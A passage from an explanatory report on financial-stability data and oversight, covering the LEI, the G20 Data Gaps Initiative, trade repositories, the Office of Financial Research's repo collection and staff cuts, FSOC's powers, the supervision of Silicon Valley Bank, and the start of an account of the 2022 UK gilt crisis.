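Estimates of savings are easier to find, and come mostly from the system's promoters. In 2017 GLEIF and the consultancy McKinsey estimated that wider use of LEIs would save investment banks more than $150 million a year in processing trades and taking on clients. Wolf (2019), in *Financial Stability Board's (FSB) New Peer Review on LEI Implementation*, welcomed the FSB's review on GLEIF's behalf as reaffirming the code's "substantial benefits". The savings may well be real, but they are in banks' paperwork and don't help regulators act sooner.

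### The G20 Data Gaps Initiative

The LEI lets officials join reports about a particular firm. The G20 Data Gaps Initiative tries to make whole countries' statistics comparable. In April 2009 a G20 working group asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the FSB to find out what information had been missing in the crisis. Their report, *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009), states that the crisis "was not the result of a lack of proper economic and financial statistics", though the gaps had left officials unprepared for parts of it. Some data that would have helped, such as figures on banks' lending across borders, existed but arrived too late.

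The initiative has had three phases:

| Phase | What countries agreed to work on | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2015 | 20 recommendations, mainly on concepts and methods for measuring financial risk, cross-border links and weak points in national economies | Ministers ended the phase with more work needed |
| 2015–2021 | 20 new or revised recommendations, with specific datasets to publish regularly | Repo, commercial property prices and several other datasets incomplete |
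| 2022–2027 | 14 recommendations on climate, household inequality, financial technology and access to private data | 38 of 300 gaps closed by August 2025 |

In the second phase, countries' targets included publishing seven quarterly indicators of their financial systems' health and reporting who issues and holds debt securities, what their banks lend abroad, and what governments owe. The IMF and FSB tracked each country on a traffic-light chart showing which targets it had met, partly met or missed. Their *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022) records the results at the end of 2021. All G20 members reported at least six of the seven indicators, but only ten reported commercial property prices. Only some countries had started sending the FSB detailed data on repo and similar loans, thirteen years after lenders' withdrawal from repo helped to bring down Lehman.

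The third phase moved away from financial crises. Seven of its twelve recommendations with measurable targets concern climate or energy. The IMF says the programme reflects the G20's priorities at the time, and the agencies responsible for the older topics still monitor them separately.

Countries report their own progress. A gap counts as closed once a country publishes the data on an official website, though sometimes a less demanding fallback target is enough. The IMF's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* (2025) covers 25 participants and twelve recommendations, or 300 possible gaps. Countries had closed 38 and were working on 187. They considered five irrelevant to their economies and agreed that the other 70 mattered but had other priorities. Energy accounts made up 14 of the 38 closed gaps. No country had closed the gap on digital money.

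Where a country didn't answer the survey, the IMF used the assessment of the international team working on that topic. The teams sometimes correct answers that overstate progress. South Korea and the EU had counted their data on household income as complete in 2024, but the 2025 report moved both back to "being addressed" because they published too slowly. Participation is voluntary, and at the initiative's 2025 conference the IMF (2025) listed tight resources and reduced engagement among the risks to the third phase.

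This scoring measures publication. Nobody loses a green light because no official ever used the data.

### Totals and single firms

Most of the initiative's output consists of aggregates, which are totals for a whole sector or country and don't show how debts are spread among firms. Suppose a country's statistics show that its banks have lent $6 billion to funds in the Cayman Islands. The figure is the same whether one fund owes $6 billion or sixty funds owe $100 million each, but only in the first case could a single default threaten several banks at once. Aggregates can also be wrong for years without anyone noticing, as the American figures on Cayman funds' holdings of Treasuries were.

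Averages hide weak firms in a similar way. If nine banks have capital ratios of 13 percent and a tenth has 3 percent, the average is a healthy-looking 12 percent. The second phase therefore included work on measures of how such figures are spread across banks. These measures would show that a bank was at 3 percent without naming it.

In 2009 the IMF and FSB also asked for better data on named institutions, covering the links between them and "crowded trades", in which many large firms make the same bet. They warned that confidentiality rules and legal limits on what supervisors could share would make this difficult. Supervisors usually collect a bank's data under laws that limit who else can see it, and these limits often apply to foreign regulators. The limits are justified because a bank may be less frank if it expects its answers to be shared, and a leak about a weak bank can start a run.

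Under the compromise for the world's largest banks, countries agreed to provide figures on each bank's exposures to whole countries and sectors within 50 days, and to work towards weekly data on its exposures to other named institutions. By 2022 many of these banks were reporting regularly. But the data goes only to limited groups of users, as needed. An official outside those groups, perhaps in a smaller country where one of the banks does a lot of business, would see little of it.

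The third phase includes two recommendations on sharing data and getting access to private and administrative records. In the 2025 survey, 11 of the 25 participants reported that access had improved over the year, 10 reported no change and 4 did not answer. Some participants were still waiting for agreements between their own statistics offices, central banks and other agencies.

### Trade repositories

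Derivatives show that officials can collect a great deal of data on individual firms and still be unable to add it up. In September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all their privately traded derivatives to trade repositories, such as those that hold the EU's EMIR reports. American firms began reporting swaps at the end of 2012, and European firms followed in February 2014.

In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the CFTC, said that the agency's programs had crashed when staff tried to load the files. He also said that staff could not find the trades of the "London Whale", a JPMorgan Chase trader whose group had lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives the year before. Rival traders had spotted the position from its effect on prices.

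Even clean files would have been hard to add up. Suppose a European bank and a fund agree a swap with a notional value of $100 million. Under the EU's original rules both sides report it, so an analyst who can't match the two reports counts $200 million. If they then pass the swap to a clearing house, one contract becomes two, each with two reports, and the count can reach $400 million. Missing reports can also cause an undercount.

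The LEI identifies who made a trade. Analysts also need a transaction identifier, so that two reports of one swap carry the same code, and a product identifier, so that firms describe the same kind of contract in the same way. International bodies finished the technical guidance for both in 2018 and agreed who would run them in 2019. In 2022 the IMF and FSB still expected countries to introduce them later that year. The EU moved to the new standards in April 2024, more than fourteen years after the leaders' agreement. China published its standards in September 2024 and was still discussing how to apply them in April 2025.

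Another obstacle was that some countries' privacy and banking laws prevented banks from naming their clients to a foreign repository, so the banks masked the names. Masked reports can't be used to find a firm that has the same bet at a dozen banks. FSB members had promised to remove such barriers by mid-2018, but the 2022 assessment still described countries as "taking actions" on them.

The repositories have improved, as ESMA's later reconstruction of the Archegos positions showed.

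### Has better linkage led officials to act sooner?

The IMF and FSB argue that the initiative "has proven its value" in the pandemic, but their examples don't quite support this. The Bank of Japan used new repo data to study how the market behaved in March 2020, but published the study in 2021. The IMF and FSB say only that Canada's new quarterly figures on household wealth were "available for use" in setting its response, and the figures they cite came out in October 2021, nineteen months after the pandemic began. Indonesia used house prices to help set limits on mortgage lending, and German officials watch commercial property for signs of trouble. These uses are worthwhile, but they are research, rule-making and routine monitoring. The best candidate for a faster intervention is the Bank of England's use of repository data during the 2022 crisis in British government bonds.

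Supporters can fairly reply that this is the wrong test for infrastructure. A common code helps everyone who later joins two datasets, often for purposes its designers never thought of, and it has to exist before the emergency. In September 2008 the Fed needed four days to get a list of Lehman's counterparties. With LEIs on every contract and a working repository, staff could probably have produced much of that list in an afternoon.

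The reply is convincing about what the LEI could do in a crisis, but less so about what it has done so far. Fire crews visibly use house numbers every day. An equivalent success for the LEI would be a regulator urgently needing one firm's total debts and getting them within an hour. GLEIF and the FSB would have strong reason to publicise such a case. However, some cases may be confidential, and few crises have tested the system, so the lack of examples is only moderate evidence against the LEI.

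The evidence so far suggests that shared codes have mainly made later analysis cheaper and more reliable. That may be enough to justify the LEI, since a firm pays only a small yearly fee and handling one failure well could save enough to pay for the whole system. The case that the Data Gaps Initiative speeds up interventions is weaker. It produces mostly national totals, often months old, and even perfect totals would not have shown the supervisor that Northgate owed $6 billion.

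## Who reads the data: the Office of Financial Research

Shared codes let a computer add up what one firm owes, but somebody still has to judge whether the total is dangerous. Congress assigned much of that analysis to the Office of Financial Research, which collects and studies data for the stability council. The office had 205 employees in January 2025 and 109 by the end of September, and the Treasury planned to keep about 70 in 2026.

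### Powers and funding

The office can write rules that make financial firms send it data, and it can subpoena information. Both powers cover only collecting and standardising data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). The office can't order a firm to borrow less or hold more cash, so an analyst who finds a danger has to persuade another agency to deal with it.

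The office is part of the Treasury, though Congress tried to give it some independence. The president appoints its director for a six-year term, with the Senate's approval. The director must consult the Treasury secretary about the budget and research but makes the final decisions. These protections have been weak. The president can dismiss a director without giving a reason, no director has served a full term, and the office has had no permanent director since 2022.

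Every bank holding company with more than $250 billion in assets pays fees that fund the office, so Congress doesn't vote on its budget each year. The office avoids an annual fight over money, but an administration that dislikes the office can shrink it without asking Congress. Its budget roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024 and has since fallen.

### Direct repo loans

Some repo loans go through a clearing house, and others settle on Bank of New York Mellon's platform. Officials can get the records of either kind from a single company. The rest are direct loans between two firms, and only those firms have the records. Hedge funds do most of their repo this way. According to the Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024), the hedge fund LTCM had repo deals with 75 trading partners, many of which reportedly didn't know how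 much it owed the others.

| Date | Step towards data on direct repo loans |
|---|---|
| September 1998 | Banks rescue LTCM |
| September 2008 | Lehman fails after lenders withdraw from repo |
| July 2010 | Congress creates the office and lets it require data from firms |
| 2016 | The stability council calls for a permanent collection of repo data |
| 2019 | The office starts collecting data on cleared repo only |
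| June 2022 | Nine firms volunteer data on their direct loans for three business days |
| January 2023 | The office proposes a rule |
| May 2024 | The office adopts the final rule |
| 3 December 2024 | Large brokers and dealers start reporting daily |
| 1 July 2025 | Other large financial firms start reporting daily |

Full data arrived nine years after the council asked for it, almost seventeen years after Lehman's failure and nearly twenty-seven after LTCM's rescue. In the meantime, repo rates spiked in September 2019 and the Treasury market broke down in March 2020. Both times, officials could not see a large part of the lending.

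The first reports arrived less than two years after the office proposed a rule, so most of the delay came before the proposal. Staffing may explain some of it. Kutler (2026) reports in *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* that the office went from 210 employees to 152 in fiscal 2018 and lost another 40 positions soon afterwards. The office also dealt with cleared repo first, which was easier because one clearing house had the records.

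The 2022 pilot was tiny, but it showed why officials need to see individual loans. A repo lender normally lends a little less than the value of the bonds it takes as collateral. The difference, called a haircut, protects the lender if the borrower defaults and the bonds lose value. Dealers in the pilot made many loans with no haircut.

A loan without a haircut can be less risky than it looks, because it is often half of a pair. Suppose a fund borrows $100 million from a dealer against older Treasuries and lends the same dealer $100 million against newly issued ones, with both loans ending on the same day. The cash cancels out. If the fund defaults, the dealer loses money only if the older Treasuries have fallen in value relative to the newer ones. The office's researchers later estimated that 68 percent of hedge funds' lending against Treasuries was part of such a package. An analyst who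 had only each fund's total borrowing could not see which loans offset each other. Larger haircuts would still protect dealers better in an extreme market, and the office's 2022 account of the pilot left open how much risk lending without them creates.

Under the 2024 rule, a firm with at least $10 billion of direct repo borrowing has to report 32 items on every outstanding loan each business day, including the names of the lender and the borrower. The office expected about 40 brokers and dealers to file, covering more than 90 percent of the market. Officials who rely on Form PF, by contrast, may wait almost five months to learn of a fund's position.

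### What the daily reports have shown

The first finding was that the market was bigger than the office had thought. Direct repo averaged $5.0 trillion a day in the third quarter of 2025, out of $12.6 trillion for all repo, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025). In its 2024 rule, the office had estimated direct repo at $2.3 trillion, using figures for late 2021. By 2025 its researchers had a much closer estimate from other methods, so the new data raised their estimate of the whole market by only about $700 billion, or 6 percent. The new data are therefore more useful for the names and terms of the loans than for the total.

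The Office of Financial Research's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) shows that direct repo uses about ten times as many different securities as collateral as the other kinds do, and that foreign government bonds back about a fifth of it. Most of the outstanding loans last longer than a week, so they are less likely to disappear overnight. About $1.5 trillion of the loans that funds and other non-banks report are with partners that don't file reports, such as foreign firms. Officials would have missed these loans if they had collected data only from dealers.

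The reports also overturned the office's forecast of how the SEC's clearing rule would affect direct repo. In 2024 the office expected the rule to shrink that market to between $300 billion and $600 billion. Using the reported data, it estimated that the rule might move about $1.5 trillion into clearing houses, according to Crane Data, which covers money market funds. That would leave some $3.5 trillion. Part of the gap comes from the market's growth and from foreign-currency loans that the earlier figures missed. Still, a regulator relying on the 2024 forecast would have expected clearing to nearly eliminate the least visible part of the market.

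Daily reports can also reveal temporary changes in behaviour at year-end. The share of Treasury repo covered by the SEC's forthcoming rule that went through a clearing house rose from about 55 percent in July 2025 to 72 percent at the end of December, then fell to about 62 percent, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* (2026). The largest global banks accounted for almost all of the fall. Regulators use these banks' year-end figures to set an extra capital requirement, which clearing reduces, so the banks may have moved loans into clearing temporarily to lower it. Someone who saw only the December figures would think the industry was much closer to being ready for the rule than it is.

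This helps the SEC carry out a rule, since the agency has to judge whether firms can meet the June 2027 deadline. Any benefit in a crisis would come later.

### Public monitors

The office also publishes several free online monitors. The Short-term Funding Monitor tracks repo rates and volumes daily, and others cover money market funds, large banks and general financial stress. The Hedge Fund Monitor, released in fiscal 2024, shows hedge funds' total exposures, leverage and returns. It relies heavily on Form PF, so much of its data is months old.

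The most widely used product of the office's data is probably the Secured Overnight Financing Rate. The New York Fed uses the data on cleared repo to calculate this interest rate, as Brookings explains, and many business loans, mortgages and derivatives are tied to it. Lenders and borrowers would notice within a day if the data stopped.

### The staff cuts

The cuts began soon after the first dealers started reporting. In 2025 about 30 percent of its staff accepted the government's offer of paid leave followed by resignation, and others left on their own. On 2 March 2026 the Treasury told the rest that it would abolish a significant number of positions, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis*. The layoffs were due by 15 May. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and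 Report FY 2027* gives the plan by division, in full-time posts:

| Division | Fiscal 2025 | Plan for 2026 and 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 29 | 10 |
| Technology | 68 | 22 |
| Research and analysis | 40 | 24 |
| Leadership and support | 52 | 16 |
| Total | 189 | 72 |

The research division loses the smallest share of its posts, but the budget still leaves the office with far fewer people to read its data. Spending on pay and benefits falls from $57.7 million in 2025 to $23.9 million in 2027, while spending on everything else, including computers, contractors and data, falls only from $42.8 million to $38.1 million.

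The Treasury presents the cuts as part of the administration's drive for efficiency. The office also credits artificial intelligence with making it more efficient, and lists uses such as data processing, security checks and a chatbot that helps staff with writing and analysis. Software could plausibly do more of the reading, but somebody would still have to decide which patterns justify calling another agency. One employee told Government Executive that the administration did not want an early warning system. The Treasury did not comment.

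The office does not seem to have published a headcount since the layoffs were due. Its repo work has continued. In March 2026 it published a study of who lends and borrows in the repo market, and in August it published the clearing analysis and said that the repo collections would go on. It has also kept its monitors running, although Government Executive's sources described efforts to limit what it publishes.

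The office has closed the Joint Analysis Data Environment, a computer platform opened in 2023 where staff from all the council's agencies could study the same data together. It has also ended research partnerships and buys less outside data. Its remaining platform is open to its own staff, the council's secretariat and approved Treasury users. Analysts at the SEC or the Federal Reserve can still ask for data, but they depend more on the office's smaller staff to supply it.

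### Duplication, intrusion and early warning

Republicans in Congress have tried to abolish or defund the office since at least 2017. In 2025 the House passed a budget provision that would have capped the fees that fund the office and the council at a total of about $16 million a year, when the two were spending about $136 million. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision could not go into the budget bill. The savings would have been small because banks pay the fees. The Congressional Budget Office estimated them at $292 million over ten years.

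Critics such as Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, argue that the office repeats other agencies' work. That is a fair criticism of some of its work. Its annual survey of risks covers much the same ground as the reports of the council and the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Reserve has a division for financial stability. Others could also rebuild the monitors that use public data. But no other agency collects the data on direct repo, and the Congressional Research Service points out that another agency might not have the legal authority to take over the collection. An administration that wanted only to end the duplication could cut the annual survey and keep a larger data team.

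Others have complained that the office exceeded its powers in collecting firms' data and put the data at risk of hacking and leaks. Kutler replies that the Dodd-Frank Act gave the office explicit authority and that it has never had a data breach. The security worry is still reasonable, since a list of who lends to whom would be valuable to a thief or a rival trader. The office shares the raw data only with other government agencies and publishes totals.

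Defenders call the office an early warning system, and their best example is the Treasury basis trade. In *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, Greg Feldberg, a former colleague of the office's researchers who is now at Yale, writes that they warned about the trade long before March 2020 and later found that it was not the biggest cause of the stress. The warnings suggest that the office did its job, but hedge funds kept expanding their Treasury positions until February 2020, and nobody appears to have restrained them because of the warnings. The later finding makes it less certain that restraining the trade would have prevented the breakdown.

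The repo data was first tested by market volatility in April 2025, when dealers had been filing daily reports for four months. Analysts could check almost immediately whether lenders were abandoning hedge funds, a question that took researchers more than a year to answer after March 2020. The reports did not show the swaps that funds held alongside their bonds, so analysts could not have measured the swap trade from them alone. The office's annual report describes the data as "helpful in analyzing market volatility in April" but does not mention any decision that the data changed. Repo lending continued normally and the Federal Reserve did not intervene, so at most the data could have given officials a reason to wait.

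There is no documented case of an agency acting sooner because of the office's work. The original hope was that the office and the council would spot threats early and regulators or Congress would deal with them. The Congressional Research Service concludes that this has arguably not happened in fifteen years. Some successes may be secret, because the office answers many of the council's questions in private. But an example would have helped the more than fifty economists and former officials, including Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, who urged Congress in June 2025 to save the office. In their letter, they credited it, more modestly, with "important contributions" to regulators' understanding of risk.

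In its performance measures, the office reports that it answered every research request from the council on time in each year from 2021 to 2025, but it publishes no measure of what the council's members did with the answers.

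## Who can act on the data: the US stability council and Silicon Valley Bank

The Office of Financial Research can only warn. The Financial Stability Oversight Council and individual agencies share the power to act on its warnings. A known danger can go unchecked because no official has the authority to deal with it, or because those who have it don't use it. The council has fairly little authority. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that failed in March 2023, had plenty, and they had been documenting its problems for sixteen months before it failed.

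### What the council can do

The council has ten voting members, nearly all of them heads of federal agencies, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. The GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) sets out how it had used its main powers by the middle of that year:

| Power | Effect | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Designate a non-bank firm | The Federal Reserve supervises the firm and sets stricter rules for it | Four firms in 2013 and 2014 |
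| Designate a market utility, such as a clearing house | The utility must meet stricter risk standards | Eight in July 2012 |
| Designate a payment, clearing or settlement activity | Financial firms that engage in it can face stricter standards | Never |
| Formally recommend a rule to an agency | The agency adopts it or explains in writing why not | Once, in November 2012 |
| Make recommendations in its annual report | None of them binds anyone | Every year since 2011 |

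The four firms were the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and General Electric's lending arm. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation. The judge ruled that the council had not followed its own process and had counted the benefits of designation but not the cost to the company. The council dropped its appeal in January 2018, and by that October it had released the other three firms. General Electric's lending arm had sold much of its business before its release, and designation is arguably meant to encourage firms to shrink in this way.

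In its one formal recommendation, the council proposed that the SEC reform money market funds. The SEC wrote its own rules in 2014, and the council did not pursue the matter further. In March 2020, investors withdrew about 30 percent of the assets in one type of money market fund within two weeks.

The GAO's main criticism is that the council's stronger powers mostly apply to particular firms and utilities, while many risks arise from what a lot of firms do at once. For example, if every member of the council wanted hedge funds to borrow less for the Treasury basis trade, the council could recommend a limit to the SEC, but the SEC could decline. The council could also designate one large fund, but other funds could then take over its trades. In 2016 the GAO asked Congress to consider aligning the council's authority with its mission. Congress had not done so by June 2023, and the GAO asked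 again.

The council's staff told the GAO that the council had rarely needed its formal powers because the annual report could deal with most risks. The GAO examined 164 of the report's recommendations on six topics from 2015 to 2022. More than half did not name anyone responsible, only 7 percent gave a date, and about half the recommended actions were to assess, monitor, coordinate or consider something. The staff replied that the agencies help write the recommendations and know which ones apply to them.

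That is plausible, but it weakens the GAO's argument a little. The voting members run the agencies that would have to carry out any binding order, so if they all wanted a rule, they could often adopt it themselves. When they don't, the council's lack of authority may be only part of the reason.

### The council in 2026

The council's guidance on designating firms has changed with each administration. The 2019 version made designation a last resort and required the council to compare costs with benefits and to judge how likely the firm was to become distressed. The 2023 version dropped those requirements. On 25 March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose new guidance that would largely restore the 2019 approach, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). A firm under review would generally have 180 days to fix the problem before being designated, according to FindKnowDo's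 *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*.

Industry groups, including the Investment Adviser Association, supported the change. Three advocacy groups objected in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* that the change would make dangerous firms harder to designate. The council was still working on the final text at its July meeting, according to the Treasury's readout (2026).

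Either version of the guidance may matter less than the argument suggests. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the council has not designated a firm in over a decade. That period includes more than two years under the easier 2023 guidance. The stricter text would matter most to a future council that wanted to designate a firm, because a court could hold it to its own procedures, as the judge did in MetLife's case.

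The council's current priorities include artificial intelligence and household finances. It discussed private credit in March. On 29 September its members heard that the financial system remained resilient, discussed fraud against households and approved a 2027 budget of $9.3 million, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

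### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve and a California agency supervised Silicon Valley Bank directly. They could inspect its books, order it to fix problems and restrict its business, so weak powers can't explain its failure.

SVB's customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors. As investment in start-ups surged, the bank's assets grew from $62 billion in August 2019 to $188 billion in October 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by 4.75 percentage points between March 2022 and March 2023.

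Accounting rules let a bank value a bond at roughly what it paid if it intends to keep the bond until it matures, but it must disclose the market value. SVB's published accounts for the end of 2022 therefore showed that the bonds it intended to keep to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value on its books, a gap almost as large as the bank's own capital of about $16 billion.

Such a loss does little harm unless the bank has to sell the bonds to repay depositors. Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor, and about 90% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. Its customers therefore had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and many had the same investors, so they were likely to hear of it at the same time.

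Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised the bank later went through the records. Their review, *Federal Reserve Supervision* (2023), and its companion chapters give the sequence:

| Date | What supervisors found or did |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Make six findings about how the bank manages its cash, including a weak stress test |
| 31 May 2022 | Find the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit ineffective |
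| June 2022 | List SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital |
| 17 August 2022 | Downgrade the bank's management and overall ratings |
| August and September 2022 | Receive stress tests showing shortfalls of $18 billion over 30 days and $23 billion over 90 |
| 15 November 2022 | Criticise the bank's modelling of interest rates |
| 1 December 2022 | Warn senior officials that customers have taken out a net $49 billion that year |
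| 14 February 2023 | Brief the Federal Reserve's governors on bond losses, using SVB as an example |

The stability council's committees and members discussed interest rate risk too, at 12 meetings between June 2022 and January 2023, according to the GAO. The council's annual report recommended that supervisors "ensure that banks maintain adequate capital and liquidity".

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Thirteen concerned computer systems and data, six concerned cash and one concerned interest rates. This gives some support to a witness who told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors already had considerable tools but needed to focus them on the core financial risks that sank the bank.

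### Why supervisors waited

From July 2022 SVB had to hold enough readily usable assets to get through 30 days of stress. The bank's own tests showed that it didn't, so it was apparently breaking a binding rule. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that an order to raise cash immediately would have been appropriate. Supervisors instead accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational", meaning it owned the bonds but had not arranged enough ways to borrow against them quickly. In October the bank changed the assumptions in its test, which cut its 30-day requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to check it during their 2023 review.

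In late 2021 a new and larger team of supervisors considered downgrading Silicon Valley Bank's governance rating, but a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier. The new team and its colleagues decided they needed more evidence, and supervisors did not downgrade the rating until August 2022. The downgrade created a presumption that supervisors would make the bank sign an agreement to fix its problems. The agreement was still a draft when the bank failed nearly seven months later.

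Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure in the preceding years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement about the bank's technology because they didn't expect policymakers to pursue it. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by the blogger bankregblog, calls conclusions of this kind the most interesting in the review and also "the most nebulous". The reviewers acknowledged that no formal policy had required the extra proof and that its effect on SVB was hard to judge.

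Other causes are easier to document. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for its stricter supervision of banks from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. From 2016 to 2022 the banking industry's assets grew 37 percent while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank 3 percent.

In August 2022, supervisors in San Francisco and Washington also agreed that the bank's safety did not appear to be under threat, partly because it was still performing well financially. People rarely use a strong power against a danger they don't believe in, so the supervisors' apparent unwillingness to act on SVB was partly a mistake of analysis.

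The delay mattered because the remedies got worse with time. In November 2021 interest rates had not yet risen, and the bank could have protected itself fairly cheaply. In March 2022 it began removing its existing protection. By that autumn, selling the bonds would have turned a paper loss into a real one, and an order to sell might have started the run earlier.

### The run of March 2023

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more on the morning of 10 March, when the California regulator closed the bank.

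Nobody had data on how fast deposits could leave. SVB's stress test assumed that a large part of the withdrawals in a crisis would come 31 to 90 days after the crisis began. Federal Reserve examiners reviewing the 2023 tests had concluded that the bank had not justified this assumption, but they had not yet told the bank. The Federal Reserve's wider risk reports covered rising rates, bond losses and pressure on deposits, but not the chance of a very rapid outflow, according to the review's chapter *Additional Topics*.

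A new reporting form would not have shown how fast depositors would leave, because no large American bank had ever lost deposits that quickly. The best available clues were the share of deposits that were uninsured and the similarity of the depositors, and the examiners had noted both. More frequent reports on deposits would have helped once the run began, but even a daily report would have reached officials after most of the damage was done.

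It was easier to see that SVB had few ways to turn its bonds into cash quickly. It had not signed up for one of the Federal Reserve's lending facilities, had not tested borrowing from another, and could not move its collateral to the second in time. Supervisors had criticised its emergency plans in November 2021. The reviewers think better preparation might not have saved the bank but might have slowed its failure.

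Officials moved fast once SVB had closed. On Sunday 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that they would protect all depositors of SVB and of Signature Bank in New York, which had closed that day. The Federal Reserve also offered to lend to banks against their bonds at face value, so that other banks with large unrealised losses could raise cash without selling. Officials already knew from banks' reports that other banks had such losses, which probably helped them choose the remedy, but no public evidence shows that this knowledge led them to announce it sooner. The FDIC had been no quicker with Signature, whose rating it cut only the day before the bank failed, according to JD Supra.

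### Successes that nobody sees

SVB shows that data is not sufficient, since officials had most of the relevant data and still acted too late. It doesn't follow that the data is useless, partly because successful interventions are less likely to become public. Supervisory records are normally confidential, and the Federal Reserve published SVB's because the bank had failed, as the review's *Preface* (2023) explains. If supervisors had quietly fixed the bank, its records would have stayed confidential.

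Suppose that reports flag twenty banks as fragile. Supervisors might quietly repair nineteen and miss one, which then fails. Or they might repair none, and nineteen might survive anyway because interest rates fall or their depositors stay loyal. The published record would show only one failure in either case.

SVB's file contains a small example of quiet pressure leading to change. After examiners criticised its risk management in early 2022, the bank decided to replace its chief risk officer, who left that April. The job then stayed empty until December.

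The Federal Reserve could provide better evidence by opening its files on the other banks on its June 2022 list, after some years and with names removed. The list would be a fair sample because staff drew it up before anybody knew which banks would fail. Researchers could check which banks received a warning, what they changed and how soon. They would have to account for examiners pressing the weakest banks hardest, which can make supervision look harmful. The 2018 change in the size threshold helps with this because it gave banks between $50 billion and $100 billion lighter supervision based on size alone.

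The council could do something similar with its own recommendations. The GAO found that the council had reviewed its own procedures only three times since 2013 and urged it to do so regularly. The Treasury only partly agreed.

*OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. The new rule also sets a higher threshold for formal criticism, according to Sanneh's later article. The rule might have kept SVB's examiners from spending so much effort on computer systems, but it could also discourage findings like those of November 2021, which concerned a poorly designed stress test at a profitable bank.

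The Federal Reserve has also relaxed its rating standards. About 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion of assets now count as well managed, up sharply since 2024, according to *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026). A bank can now keep that status even if one of its three ratings is at the milder "deficient" level. SVB's August 2022 ratings would have met this standard.

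## The 2022 UK gilt crisis: what officials could see and how they intervened

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had detailed records and strong powers but still acted too late. Less than six months before that bank failed, the Bank of England stopped a panic in British government bonds, known as gilts, on the third trading day after it began. The Bank did not supervise the funds at the centre of the panic or know how much they could afford to lose. But it had records of individual loans and trades, which American officials mostly lacked in March 2020, and fund managers called to say they were in trouble. The case is therefore useful for comparing what officials learn from data with what they learn from conversation.

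### Why pension schemes borrowed to buy gilts

A defined benefit pension scheme promises its members an income based on their salary and years of service. To find out whether it has enough money, it calculates what those future payments are worth today, usually with an interest rate based on gilt yields. The House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee's report *Defined benefit pensions with Liability Driven Investments* (2023) explains that a scheme needs about £67 now to pay £100 in ten years if it can earn 4 percent a year, and about £74 if it can earn 3 percent. When yields fall, the calculated value of a scheme's obligations therefore rises. Since the early 2000s, employers have had to show any shortfall on their balance sheets.

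A scheme can protect itself by holding gilts, because their prices rise when yields fall. But gilts paid little, and most schemes were in deficit from 2006 to early 2021, so they also wanted shares and other investments that might close the gap. Liability-driven investment (LDI) let them do both. In the committee's example, a scheme owes £100 and has £90. It puts £50 into an LDI fund, which borrows another £50 and buys £100 of gilts, enough to match everything the scheme owes. The scheme can invest the other £40 in shares.

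By the end of 2021 about 3,000 schemes used LDI, or about 60 percent of private-sector schemes. Large schemes ran the strategy themselves or had a manager run a separate account. Small schemes used pooled funds, which served about 60 percent of the schemes using LDI but held only about 15 percent of the money.

The gilt market was small relative to the scale of liability-driven investment (LDI). Pension schemes held about 90 percent of index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation.

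### How falling prices forced sales

Suppose a fund owns £100 of gilts, bought with £75 borrowed through repo and £25 from pension schemes. Its leverage is 4. The gilts have a duration of 20, so their price falls by about 20 percent for each percentage point that yields rise. After a one-point rise, the gilts are worth £80, the fund still owes £75, and only £5 of its own money is left. Its leverage is now 16, and a further rise of about 0.3 points would eliminate that £5.

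The fund also faces margin calls as the gilts lose value. It can get its leverage back to 4 by asking the pension schemes for £15 and repaying debt with it, which leaves £80 of gilts and £60 of debt. If the money doesn't come in time, the fund has to sell £60 of its £80 of gilts to repay debt, which leaves £20 of gilts and £15 of debt. It therefore sells £4 of gilts for each £1 it doesn't receive. If many funds sell at once, gilt prices fall further, and the funds have to sell again.

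Most of the industry borrowed less than this. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) estimates that average leverage was just under 2 at the start of September 2022 and peaked at 2.7. But a 2019 survey by the Pensions Regulator found leverage ranging from 1 to 7, according to the professional body CISI. Critics say pooled funds tended towards the higher end.

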